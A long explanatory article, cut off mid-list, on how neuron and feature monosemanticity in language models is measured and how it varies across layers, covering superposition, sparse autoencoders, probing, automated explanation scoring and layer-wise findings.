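# How the monosemanticity of neurons and features varies across the layers of large language models, and what this means for interventions

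## What are monosemantic neurons and features, and what is a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its internal state as it runs is made up of long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside such networks, want to know what those numbers represent. Some of the network's units, called neurons, are active when the text is in French and almost inactive otherwise. A neuron that responds to one recognisable thing is monosemantic. Most neurons are harder to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this, with several unrelated triggers, is polysemantic.

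Language models compute in stages called layers, and monosemantic neurons are more common in some layers than in others. This matters for interventions on a model's internals, because most of them require choosing a layer.

### The path of a token

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector called its embedding, which has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M (a small open model popular with researchers) and can have tens of thousands in large models. At this point, the token "security" in "She applied for social security" has the same vector as it would in "airport security".

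The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 of them. Each layer has two parts, although some papers call each part a layer in its own right. One part is attention, which moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at "security" can take in the fact that "social" came just before. The other part is the feed-forward block, often called the MLP, which works on each position separately. Leaving aside a step that rescales the input, the block multiplies the vector x by a matrix W, adds a constant vector b, and applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result:

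a = σ(Wx + b)

The entries of a are the neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as x has numbers, which gives Pythia-70M about 12,000 in total. A second matrix then converts a back into a vector of the original length. (The Llama models use a variant in which one set of values scales another, entry by entry.)

Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. Space in the stream is limited, since halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the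 vocabulary, and a standard function converts these into probabilities for the next token.

At the first layer, the stream encodes little more than the current token's identity, according to Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and at the last layer the prediction can be read directly from it. The paper introduces a method for translating the stream into words that the model is disposed to produce. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method returned mostly noise for roughly the first third of the layers, then concepts related to the task, and in the final few layers the predicted next token. This gives good reason to expect layers at different depths to behave differently. Since models vary in their number of layers, researchers often compare layers by relative depth. For example, layer 24 of 96 and layer 6 of 24 are both a quarter of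 the way through.

### Neurons, concepts and features

A neuron is one element of the activations inside the feed-forward block, just after the nonlinear function. A concept is a property of text that a person would recognise, such as being in French. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. A direction is a fixed mixture, such as 0.8 parts of one neuron to 0.6 parts of another. A neuron is monosemantic if one feature consists of that neuron alone and no other feature uses it.

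Papers use the word "feature" in different ways. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a human-readable property. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) calls that property a concept and uses "feature" for the whole activation vector, so its "feature decorrelation" compares entire vectors with one another.

Deciding whether a neuron or feature represents one concept also requires judgement. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for French that also fires on French names in non-French text, which could count as one concept or two. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* offers a harder case, a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics would see it respond to warmth and, for no obvious reason, to the mixing of gases,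 and would wrongly call it polysemantic.

### Why the choice of axes matters

Suppose a model has two neurons and represents two concepts, "this text is in French" and "this text is a question". In the simplest arrangement, neuron 1's value is the strength f of the first concept and neuron 2's value is the strength q of the second, so both neurons are monosemantic. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons' values become (f + q)/√2 and (q − f)/√2, so each depends on both concepts.

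| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, rotated | Neuron 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French statement | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| English question | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| French question | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The first rotated neuron rises for both French and questions, while the second falls for French and rises for questions. Both are now polysemantic, but together they carry the same information as before. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives back f, and adding them and dividing by √2 gives back q.

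A rotation like this makes no difference in the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, so one can rotate the stream and adjust every matrix to compensate, leaving the model's output unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a 200-million-parameter model after simplifying its rescaling step, and its performance barely changed. Such rotations also seem to arise naturally. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that small transformers trained independently compute the same function in streams that differ by an essentially random rotation, and that one matrix multiplication translates between them. In theory, then, it makes little sense to ask whether a particular coordinate of the stream is monosemantic.

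Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It doesn't change the values of the original pair of neurons in the table, but in the rotated pair it turns −0.71 into 0, which loses information. For example, a French statement of strength 2 and a French question with both strengths at 1 would now both give 1.41 and 0. Neurons are therefore said to form a *privileged basis*, because the architecture singles out their axes, so there is some reason to expect features to line up with them.

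There is some reason to expect individual neurons to be monosemantic, but no guarantee. The LessWrong essay describes a network that has to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural solution is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. The neurons that do this respond to both x and y, much like the rotated pair in the table, because the calculation depends on x + y and x − y.

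The theory is also not quite right about the stream. A few of the stream's coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if all directions were equivalent. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the updates to each parameter separately. When they trained a model with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers, the outliers disappeared from the stream and the model performed just as well. The special coordinates are therefore probably an unnecessary side effect of training.

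### More features than dimensions

Rotation is one cause of polysemantic neurons, and researchers could undo it by finding the right axes and rotating back. Another cause is *superposition*, which occurs when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. No rotation can undo superposition. With three concepts and two neurons, for example, no set of axes gives each concept its own axis.

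A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions because features can share a space without being exactly perpendicular. A space with d dimensions has at most d directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with d. Using these nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, since an active feature makes features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. When features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, two of them are seldom active at once, and the nonlinear function can filter out much of the remaining interference.

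Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this by training small networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones.

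Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia language models for neurons that respond to a particular two-word phrase but not to either word in other contexts. Many neurons that looked almost perfect at first also fired for a large variety of unrelated phrases when tested on a wider range of text. But when the researchers added up the activations of three such neurons from one layer, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word pair they observed. The model therefore represents the phrase as a direction across several polysemantic neurons.

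*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can exist in the same layer, and that the most frequent or important features may get their own neurons. So calling a layer "more monosemantic" is a claim about proportions or averages.

Removing superposition would not necessarily make every neuron monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain why with a small calculation involving a single on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, A to D, each followed by a different token.

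- **The neuron fires only for A.** The model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- **The neuron fires for A and B.** The model always guesses between two options, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training will favour it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are spread over many neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on the activations of a language model, usually from one layer at a time. In the version used by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes an activation vector x and performs two steps:

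c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The rows of the matrix M are a dictionary of directions, typically more of them than x has dimensions. The first step calculates how strongly each direction is present, and the second adds the directions back together in those amounts to rebuild x. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is large when the rebuilt vector differs from the original. The second is the sparsity loss, which adds up the strengths in c and so increases with every direction the autoencoder uses. The constant α sets the balance between them. Without the sparsity loss, the autoencoder could blend hundreds of directions for every input, and no single direction would need to mean anything. The reconstruction loss is needed because the autoencoder could minimize the sparsity loss alone by outputting zeros. Cunningham and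 colleagues also fix the length of each direction, since otherwise the autoencoder could lower the sparsity loss by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

Each direction in the dictionary is an SAE feature. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires on apostrophes, and removing it from the residual stream mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Bricken and colleagues broke down a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 SAE features in the dictionary they studied most closely, and into as many as 131,072 in others. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so these numbers do not measure how many features the model has. An SAE feature is best treated as a candidate for one of the model's own features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that researchers still need to check whether its apparent meaning holds up and whether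 changing it changes the model's behaviour as expected.

### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers have tried to apply these ideas in three kinds of intervention. *Regularising* adds a term to the training loss to encourage a desired property, such as activations that differ more between inputs. *Steering* changes the model's behaviour while it runs, by adding a vector to its activations or setting an SAE feature to a chosen value. *Editing* alters particular weights or neurons, for example to replace a fact the model has learned. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists steering and knowledge editing among the ways interpretability could support AI safety.

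Switching off the neuron described by Bricken and colleagues to suppress Korean would also interfere with citations and HTTP requests. A neuron that responded only to Korean would avoid this problem, so a layer full of monosemantic neurons looks like a good place to intervene.

Even if monosemanticity differs by depth, it may not tell us where to intervene. Steering does not need monosemantic neurons, because a vector can point along a feature that is spread over many of them. A neuron with a clear meaning may also have little influence on the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that some representations span several layers, so layers may be the wrong unit to study. The evidence also comes mostly from open models of 70 million to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

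## How is monosemanticity measured in each layer?

Proving that a neuron is monosemantic requires showing that only one concept activates it. Gurnee and colleagues consider this extremely difficult, because it takes a precise definition of the concept and a search through billions of tokens for exceptions. A neuron that responds to French might also respond to something so rare that a random sample of text would probably miss it.

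Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. To compare layers, they usually apply a measure to a sample of neurons or SAE features from each layer and average the results. Most evidence on layers comes from eight measures, which capture quite different things. Several can give a polysemantic neuron a high score.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. In sparse probing, the probe uses only k neurons from one layer. If it does well with k = 1, a single neuron carries most of the information needed to predict the property.

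Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 concepts this way in seven Pythia models. For each concept they needed labelled texts, such as parliamentary speeches in nine languages. They then followed these steps in each layer:

1. Run the model on the texts and record each neuron's activations. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, average them over the passage.
2. Rank the neurons, for example by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without the concept, and select k of them.
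3. Train a classifier on those k neurons and test it on new texts.

The main result is an F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really have the concept, with recall, the share of texts with the concept that the probe flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose 110 of 1,000 texts are in French and the probe flags 150 texts, including 100 of the French ones. Precision is 100/150, or 0.67, recall is 100/110, or 0.91, and F1 is 0.77. Even random neurons are informative, which makes this score less impressive. Averaged over models and concepts, using the best layer for each, one random neuron gave an F1 of 0.57 and the neuron with the largest difference in activation gave 0.83.

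High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron is polysemantic or represents something broader than its label. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B, for instance, fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than its label, such as only French nouns when the label is French.

These numbers depend heavily on which texts without the concept are in the test set. For example, a neuron that fires on every word of a title and on 1% of all other words has a precision of 99% if titles make up half of the test set. In ordinary text, where titles might make up 1% of the words, its precision is only 50%. Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron with this problem. It reached an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but those titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The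 rest were on section headings.

Results for larger values of k are also ambiguous. If one neuron predicts a concept poorly but several together predict it well, the concept may be in superposition, or the model may have separate neurons for its parts. For example, a model could recognise athletes through one neuron per sport. Sparse probing also tests only labelled concepts, so it would miss monosemantic neurons for other concepts, even if they filled a layer.

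### The weight-bias product

The weight-bias product is the length of a neuron's input weight vector times its bias, so computing it requires no text. Gurnee and colleagues treat strongly negative values as a sign of superposition. A negative bias can push interference from overlapping features below zero, where ReLU removes it, while large weights keep the intended signal above zero.

They support this with an idealised case in which a model stores n features in two dimensions. The features are mutually exclusive, like two-word phrases, of which only one can end at a given token. Their directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius α, and each feature has a neuron whose weights point in its direction. When a feature is active, its own neuron receives α² and the neurons on either side receive α² cos(2π/n). For the right neuron to output 1 and its neighbours to output 0, two equations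 must hold:

α² + b = 1

α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0

Solving them gives α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and

b = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

Gurnee and colleagues present this last expression as the weight-bias product, and Yan and colleagues repeat it. In fact it is the bias alone. The product also includes the weight length, α, which makes it more negative:

| Features in two dimensions (n) | Published formula (bias alone) | Weight length | Weight-bias product |
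|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | −2.4 | 1.8 | −4.5 |
| 16 | −12.1 | 3.6 | −44 |

The error matters little because both columns fall as the space becomes more crowded, and because Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the actual weight lengths and biases for real models.

A bigger problem is that every neuron in this idealised case is monosemantic, since it fires for exactly one feature. The superposition is in the two-dimensional space that the neurons read from. A neuron can therefore have a strongly negative product and still be perfectly monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their construction describes superposition in the residual stream, and they think it plausible that more superposition there goes along with more among neurons. They add that something else might produce the same pattern of weights, and that models may be able to compute with superposed features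 without producing this pattern.

The product is also unavailable for some models. The Llama models have no biases, so there is nothing to multiply.

### The Monosemanticity Score

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, wanted a measure that they could calculate while a model was still training. They used the Monosemanticity Score (MS), which compares a neuron's output z on one input with its outputs on other inputs:

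MS = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z̄ is the neuron's mean output and S² is the sample variance. The score is high when the output is far from its mean. It needs no labels, and a program can update the mean and variance after each input without storing earlier inputs.

Three neurons show how it behaves. Each outputs either 5 or 0 on 100 inputs:

| Inputs on which the neuron outputs 5 | Mean | Variance | MS on those inputs |
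|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 98.0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 48.5 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 6.31 | 0.99 |

The choice of 5 makes no difference. With many inputs, a neuron that is active on a fraction p of them has a score of about (1 − p)/p when active. The score therefore measures how rarely a neuron fires. The neuron in the second row scores 48.5 whether the two inputs that activate it are both about chess or one is about chess and the other about tax law.

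Conversely, a monosemantic neuron gets a low score if its concept is common in the texts. A neuron that activates equally on every French text and never on any other would score 99 if French made up 1% of the texts, 8 if it were one of nine equally common languages, and 1 if it made up half. Scores are comparable between layers only when researchers use the same texts for each.

To compare layers, Wang and colleagues used labels again. They sampled 1,000 neurons from each model, averaged each neuron's scores separately for each label, and kept the highest average. This makes the measure more sensitive to meaning, but only to the meanings that the labels cover. Because a neuron's average score over all inputs is always close to 1, a neuron that detects a word equally common in all nine languages will also average near 1 for each language, however monosemantic it is.

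Wang and colleagues checked the score against sparse probing. In each Pythia model, they took the ten neurons that probing ranked as most monosemantic. These neurons scored much higher on texts with their concept than on other texts, and they also scored higher than ten random neurons. So the score responds to neurons that fire clearly more for one label than for others. The check did not include the harder case of neurons that fire rarely but for unrelated reasons, like those Gurnee and colleagues found for two-word phrases.

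### Feature decorrelation

Because Llama has no biases, Yan and colleagues needed another measure for it. They ran the model on 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each of three datasets, recorded a layer's entire activation vector for each text, and compared the vectors:

feature decorrelation = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Decorrelation is therefore high when a layer's activations point in very different directions for different texts.

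The measure does not depend on whether those directions line up with neurons. In the earlier example, rotating the axes made both neurons polysemantic, but feature decorrelation stays the same for every pair of texts:

| Pair of texts | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| French statement and English question | 1 | 1 |
| French statement and French question | 0.29 | 0.29 |
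| English question and French question | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A rotation preserves all angles, so the same is true for any number of neurons. Applying a nonlinear function after the rotation would change the result. However, Llama multiplies together two sets of values, only one of which has passed through a nonlinear function, and Yan and colleagues define the activations as the other set, so the objection applies directly.

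Decorrelation can also change even if the neurons of interest behave the same way. Suppose the layer has a third neuron that outputs 10 on every text. The original vectors for the French statement and the English question, (1, 0) and (0, 1), become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). Their decorrelation falls from 1 to 0.01.

Yan and colleagues justify the measure with a linear toy model, Z = WX. The columns of X are inputs, the columns of W are the directions of features, and the columns of Z are the resulting activations. They assume that the feature directions are perpendicular, so that WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D, and that XᵀX is the identity matrix. They then conclude:

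ZᵀZ = XᵀWᵀWX = D

This would mean that different inputs produce uncorrelated activations, but that follows only in special cases, such as when each input contains a single feature or all the feature directions have the same length. Perpendicular features also don't guarantee monosemantic neurons. They rule out superposition, but as the rotated neurons show, every neuron can still be polysemantic. Feature decorrelation is better understood as a measure of how varied a layer's responses are.

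### Explain-and-simulate scoring

Unlike the measures so far, the automated interpretability score depends on a description of what a neuron means. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) produced this score by using one language model to describe a neuron in words and another to predict the neuron's activations from the description.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to SAE features as follows:

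1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and record the feature's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4, and ask for a short explanation of when the feature fires.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on each token of ten new fragments.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

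A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. In the first layer listed, the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means its predictions tended slightly to fall when the real activations rose.

The score depends heavily on which fragments are chosen in the third step. *Random-only* scoring uses only random fragments, which reflect how the feature behaves in ordinary text. But many features fire so rarely that a few hundred random tokens will probably contain no strong activation. The usual solution is *top-and-random* scoring, in which half of the fragments contain very high activations. Bills and colleagues combined five fragments of each kind, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026),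 and Cunningham and colleagues did the same. Both groups got much lower scores when they used only random fragments.

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) notes that top-and-random scoring penalises predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high, and so tends to accept explanations that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't". A simulator that marked every "stop" could still achieve a high correlation. Suppose the ten fragments, which have 640 tokens in total, include five cases of "don't stop" and one other "stop". If activations are either on or off, the broad explanation scores 0.91, and it would score 1 if the sample had no other "stop".

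The method can also overlook polysemanticity, because the explanation is based only on the strongest activations. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the strongest activations of one of their polysemantic phrase neurons, 16 of the top 20 were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A model given five of those examples would probably describe the neuron as responding to German words about beauty. Top-and-random scoring would then test this description largely on more of the same words.

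Even high scores can be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined 300 explanations with scores of at least 0.8. The researchers wrote sentences that should activate the neuron if the explanation was right, and sentences containing text that did activate it. The explanations' average F1 scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.73 across settings, compared with 0 to 0.69 for randomly matched explanations. Interventions on the model also showed that the neurons had "little to no causal efficacy" with respect to the concepts in their explanations.

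Bills and colleagues did have a way of testing effects on the model, which they called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones, measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, and compared this with the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's mean:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with mean activation)

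Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that this took too many resources for routine use, and that Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation after finding it a reasonable substitute. OpenAI warns in its announcement of the same title that the explanations cover only what activates a neuron, not its effects. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be predicting a capital letter or counting sentences. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the neuron may be polysemantic or may represent one concept that is hard to put into words.

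Newer methods need less compute. In *detection*, a model judges whether a whole passage activates the feature, and in *fuzzing*, it judges whether a highlighted token does. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) adds intervention scoring, which tests explanations of what happens when researchers change a feature, and finds that it can explain features that other methods miss. Because studies use different methods, their scores are rarely comparable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices about the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in scores.

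### Intruder detection

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) leave out the written explanation. They argue that it introduces too many arbitrary choices, and that a person may recognise a pattern without being able to state it briefly.

In the intruder test, an evaluator sees five short passages. Four activate an SAE feature and have the activating tokens highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has random tokens highlighted. The evaluator has to find the intruder, and the feature's score is the share of correct answers. Random guessing would score 20%. In each trial, the four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation strengths. The final score is an average over all ten tenths, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

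Paulo and Belrose took the intruder test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.85, which supports using language models as evaluators.

A polysemantic feature can do surprisingly well on this test, for example when it has two unrelated triggers that are equally common and strong, and the evaluator always chooses a passage that doesn't match any other.

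- **Two passages for each trigger** (probability 3/8): only the intruder has no match, so the evaluator finds it.
- **Three passages for one trigger and one for the other** (probability 1/2): two passages have no match, so the evaluator is right half the time.
- **Four passages for the same trigger** (probability 1/8): the evaluator finds the intruder.

The expected score is 3/8 + 1/4 + 1/8, or 75%, which is higher than the human average on real features. For a neuron with four equally common triggers, like the one described earlier that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, the same calculation gives about 46%. The test is therefore better at detecting features with many triggers than features with two.

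Comparing passages of similar strength can also miss a feature that represents one concept when it fires strongly and another when it fires weakly, because each comparison will look consistent. Paulo and Belrose tested for this by drawing all five passages from the same feature but one of them from a different tenth by strength. If a feature simply indicated the presence of one concept, passages from different tenths should look alike, and a model should pick out the odd one only about 20% of the time. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features cannot be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

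### The judged share of activating examples

A more direct approach is to look at examples that activate a unit and count how many fit one interpretation. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, randomly selected ten SAE features from each layer they studied and up to ten activating examples for each feature. A language model, with manual checks, identified the largest group of examples that shared a concept, attribute or pattern:

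judged share = examples in the largest coherent group / all examples examined

If seven of ten examples are about football and the other three are unrelated to it, the share is 0.7. The judge is given random examples, so they include typical activations and not only the strongest.

The score has a high floor. A feature with two equally common, unrelated triggers scores about 0.62 on average over ten examples, because one trigger usually appears more often by chance. A feature with only one activating example always scores 1. The score also depends on how specific the interpretation has to be, since far more sets of examples would fit "nouns" than "surnames of French politicians".

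The measure doesn't account for recall. A feature that fires on 5% of French text and nothing else would receive a perfect score. The samples are also small. In each layer of Gemma-2-2B, Hu and colleagues used ten features from a dictionary of about 221,000, so differences between layers could easily arise by chance.

### Concept separability

A neuron may respond to several concepts at different strengths, such as about 2 for sport and about 8 for business. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) argue that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic, because its activation level indicates which concept is present. Their concept separability score measures how far apart the activations for different concepts are.

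For each of k labelled concepts, they estimate the distribution f of a neuron's activations. They average the k distributions to get a mixture M, and then calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and a distance D between 0 and 1:

JSD = H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ)) / k

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

H is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the neuron behaves the same way for every concept, because the mixture is then no more spread out than its parts, and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. A layer's score is the average of D over its neurons.

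With four concepts and neurons that have exact output levels, the formula gives some odd results:

| Behaviour of the neuron | JSD in bits | D |
|---|---|---|
| Same output for all four concepts | 0 | 0 |
| On for sport, off for the other three | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| On for sport and business, off for the other two | 1 | 0.71 |
| A different level for each concept | 2 | 1 |

A neuron that responds only to sport scores lower than one that responds to both sport and business, and a neuron that responds to all four concepts scores highest. Fereidouni and colleagues partly correct for this by setting D to 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations belong to a single concept.

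This correction probably favours SAE features, because they are exactly zero on most inputs and ordinary activations rarely are. On a set of news articles with four topics, the average score in Gemma-2-2B was 0.37 for ordinary activations and 0.65 to 0.71 for SAE features, and some of that gap may come from the correction. The ordinary activations in this comparison are coordinates of the model's hidden state, not activations inside the feed-forward block, although Fereidouni and colleagues call them neurons.

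The score is useful for interventions that suppress only a certain range of a neuron's values, but it is less reliable as a measure of monosemanticity in the usual sense. Like sparse probing, it covers only the concepts in the labelled set.

### The eight measures compared

| Measure | What it measures | Unit | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well k neurons predict a chosen concept | One neuron or a small group | Labelled texts |
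| Weight-bias product | How strongly a neuron's weights and bias filter out weak signals | One neuron | Model weights, including biases |
| Monosemanticity Score | How unusual a neuron's output is on a given input | One neuron | Texts, with labels for comparing concepts |
| Feature decorrelation | How much activations differ between texts | A whole layer | Unlabelled texts |
| Explain-and-simulate scoring | How well a short description predicts activations | One neuron or SAE feature | Unlabelled texts and two language models, or one in both roles |
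| Intruder detection | How easily an evaluator can tell activating passages from others | One SAE feature | Unlabelled texts and a human or model evaluator |
| Judged share | How many activating examples fit one interpretation | One SAE feature | Unlabelled texts and a human or model judge |
| Concept separability | How little the activations for different concepts overlap | One hidden-state coordinate or SAE feature | Labelled texts |

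## Which layers contain the most monosemantic neurons?

Studies disagree on whether the most monosemantic neurons are in the first half of the model, the middle, the later layers or both ends. Most researchers looked for particular kinds of neurons, such as detectors for single words or for languages, and reported where they found them. This can show that a layer has some monosemantic neurons, but not what share of its neurons are monosemantic.

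Layer numbers below start at 0, as in most of the papers, so layer 6 is the seventh layer.

### Phrase neurons in early layers

The most detailed evidence that early neurons are polysemantic comes from Gurnee and colleagues' study of two-word phrases in the Pythia models. They chose 21 phrases that mean something quite different from their separate words, such as "social security", "credit card" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word preceded by a different word. They then looked for neurons whose activation on the last token distinguished the passages ending with the phrase from the others.

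The neurons they found also fire for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of Pythia-70M responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which is presumably the start of "International Covenant". A simplified example with made-up activations shows how three such neurons can still identify "social security" together:

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
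| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "prime factors" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "credit card" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "living room" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each neuron responds more strongly to another phrase than to "social security", but only "social security" takes the sum above 2. Later layers can easily use the sum, because they already add up weighted inputs. The scheme works because the phrases are mutually exclusive. If "prime factors" and "credit card" could be present at once, the sum would be 4, and the model would wrongly detect "social security".

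Neurons could also be polysemantic because features point in directions unrelated to individual neurons. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 neurons in a layer that best predicted a phrase with the 50 best directions from a random set. The neurons predicted the phrases better. Usually one to five neurons stood out, followed by a long tail of slightly less informative ones. The phrases therefore partly align with individual neurons, even though those neurons are polysemantic.

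As a second piece of evidence, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the weight-bias product for every neuron in all seven models. The values were much more negative in the early layers, and they concluded that the first 25% of feed-forward layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. Layer 0 is a special case because Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, so the neurons in layer 0 receive only the current token and cannot detect phrases.

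### Word detectors in early layers

Other researchers have found early neurons with a single clear trigger. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied the OPT models, a family released by Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron's output is either exactly zero or clearly active. Voita and colleagues ran more than 5 million tokens through each model and counted a neuron as a token detector if it met three conditions:

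1. Between one and five different tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. It fires at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appears. Any token that fails this test is dropped from the neuron's list.
3. The remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

This test is stricter than most tests of monosemanticity because it requires both high precision and high recall. A neuron that fired on five unrelated tokens could still pass, but the tokens were usually variants of one word. For example, one neuron in layer 5 of the largest model detects "weather" with or without a capital letter or a preceding space.

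Voita and colleagues found 5,351 token detectors in the first half of the largest model. Different layers mostly detect different tokens, so together they cover over 10,000 tokens, although no single layer covers more than about 1,500. Token detectors make up only about 0.2% of the model's roughly 2.4 million neurons. A later neuron that responded to something broader than a few words, such as French, would not count as a token detector even if it were monosemantic.

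The first half of these models also has many "dead" neurons, which never fired on a larger sample of over 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons are dead, while the second half of the network has almost none. This makes layers hard to compare. If 700 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are dead and 100 are monosemantic, the monosemantic share is 10% of all neurons but 33% of the active ones. A dead neuron may also detect something so rare that it never appeared in the sample.

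Unlike the other OPT models, the 350-million-parameter version has no dead neurons, and its early neurons are not especially selective. It is also the only one that rescales activations after each attention and feed-forward block instead of before. A small difference in design can apparently change how monosemanticity varies with depth.

### Neurons that recur across models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a different method to find neurons that were likely to be monosemantic. They took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in all of them. For each neuron in one model, they did the following:

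1. Calculate the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in another model, over 100 million tokens, and keep the highest.
2. Repeat this after randomly rotating the other model's layers, so that its axes no longer have any special meaning.
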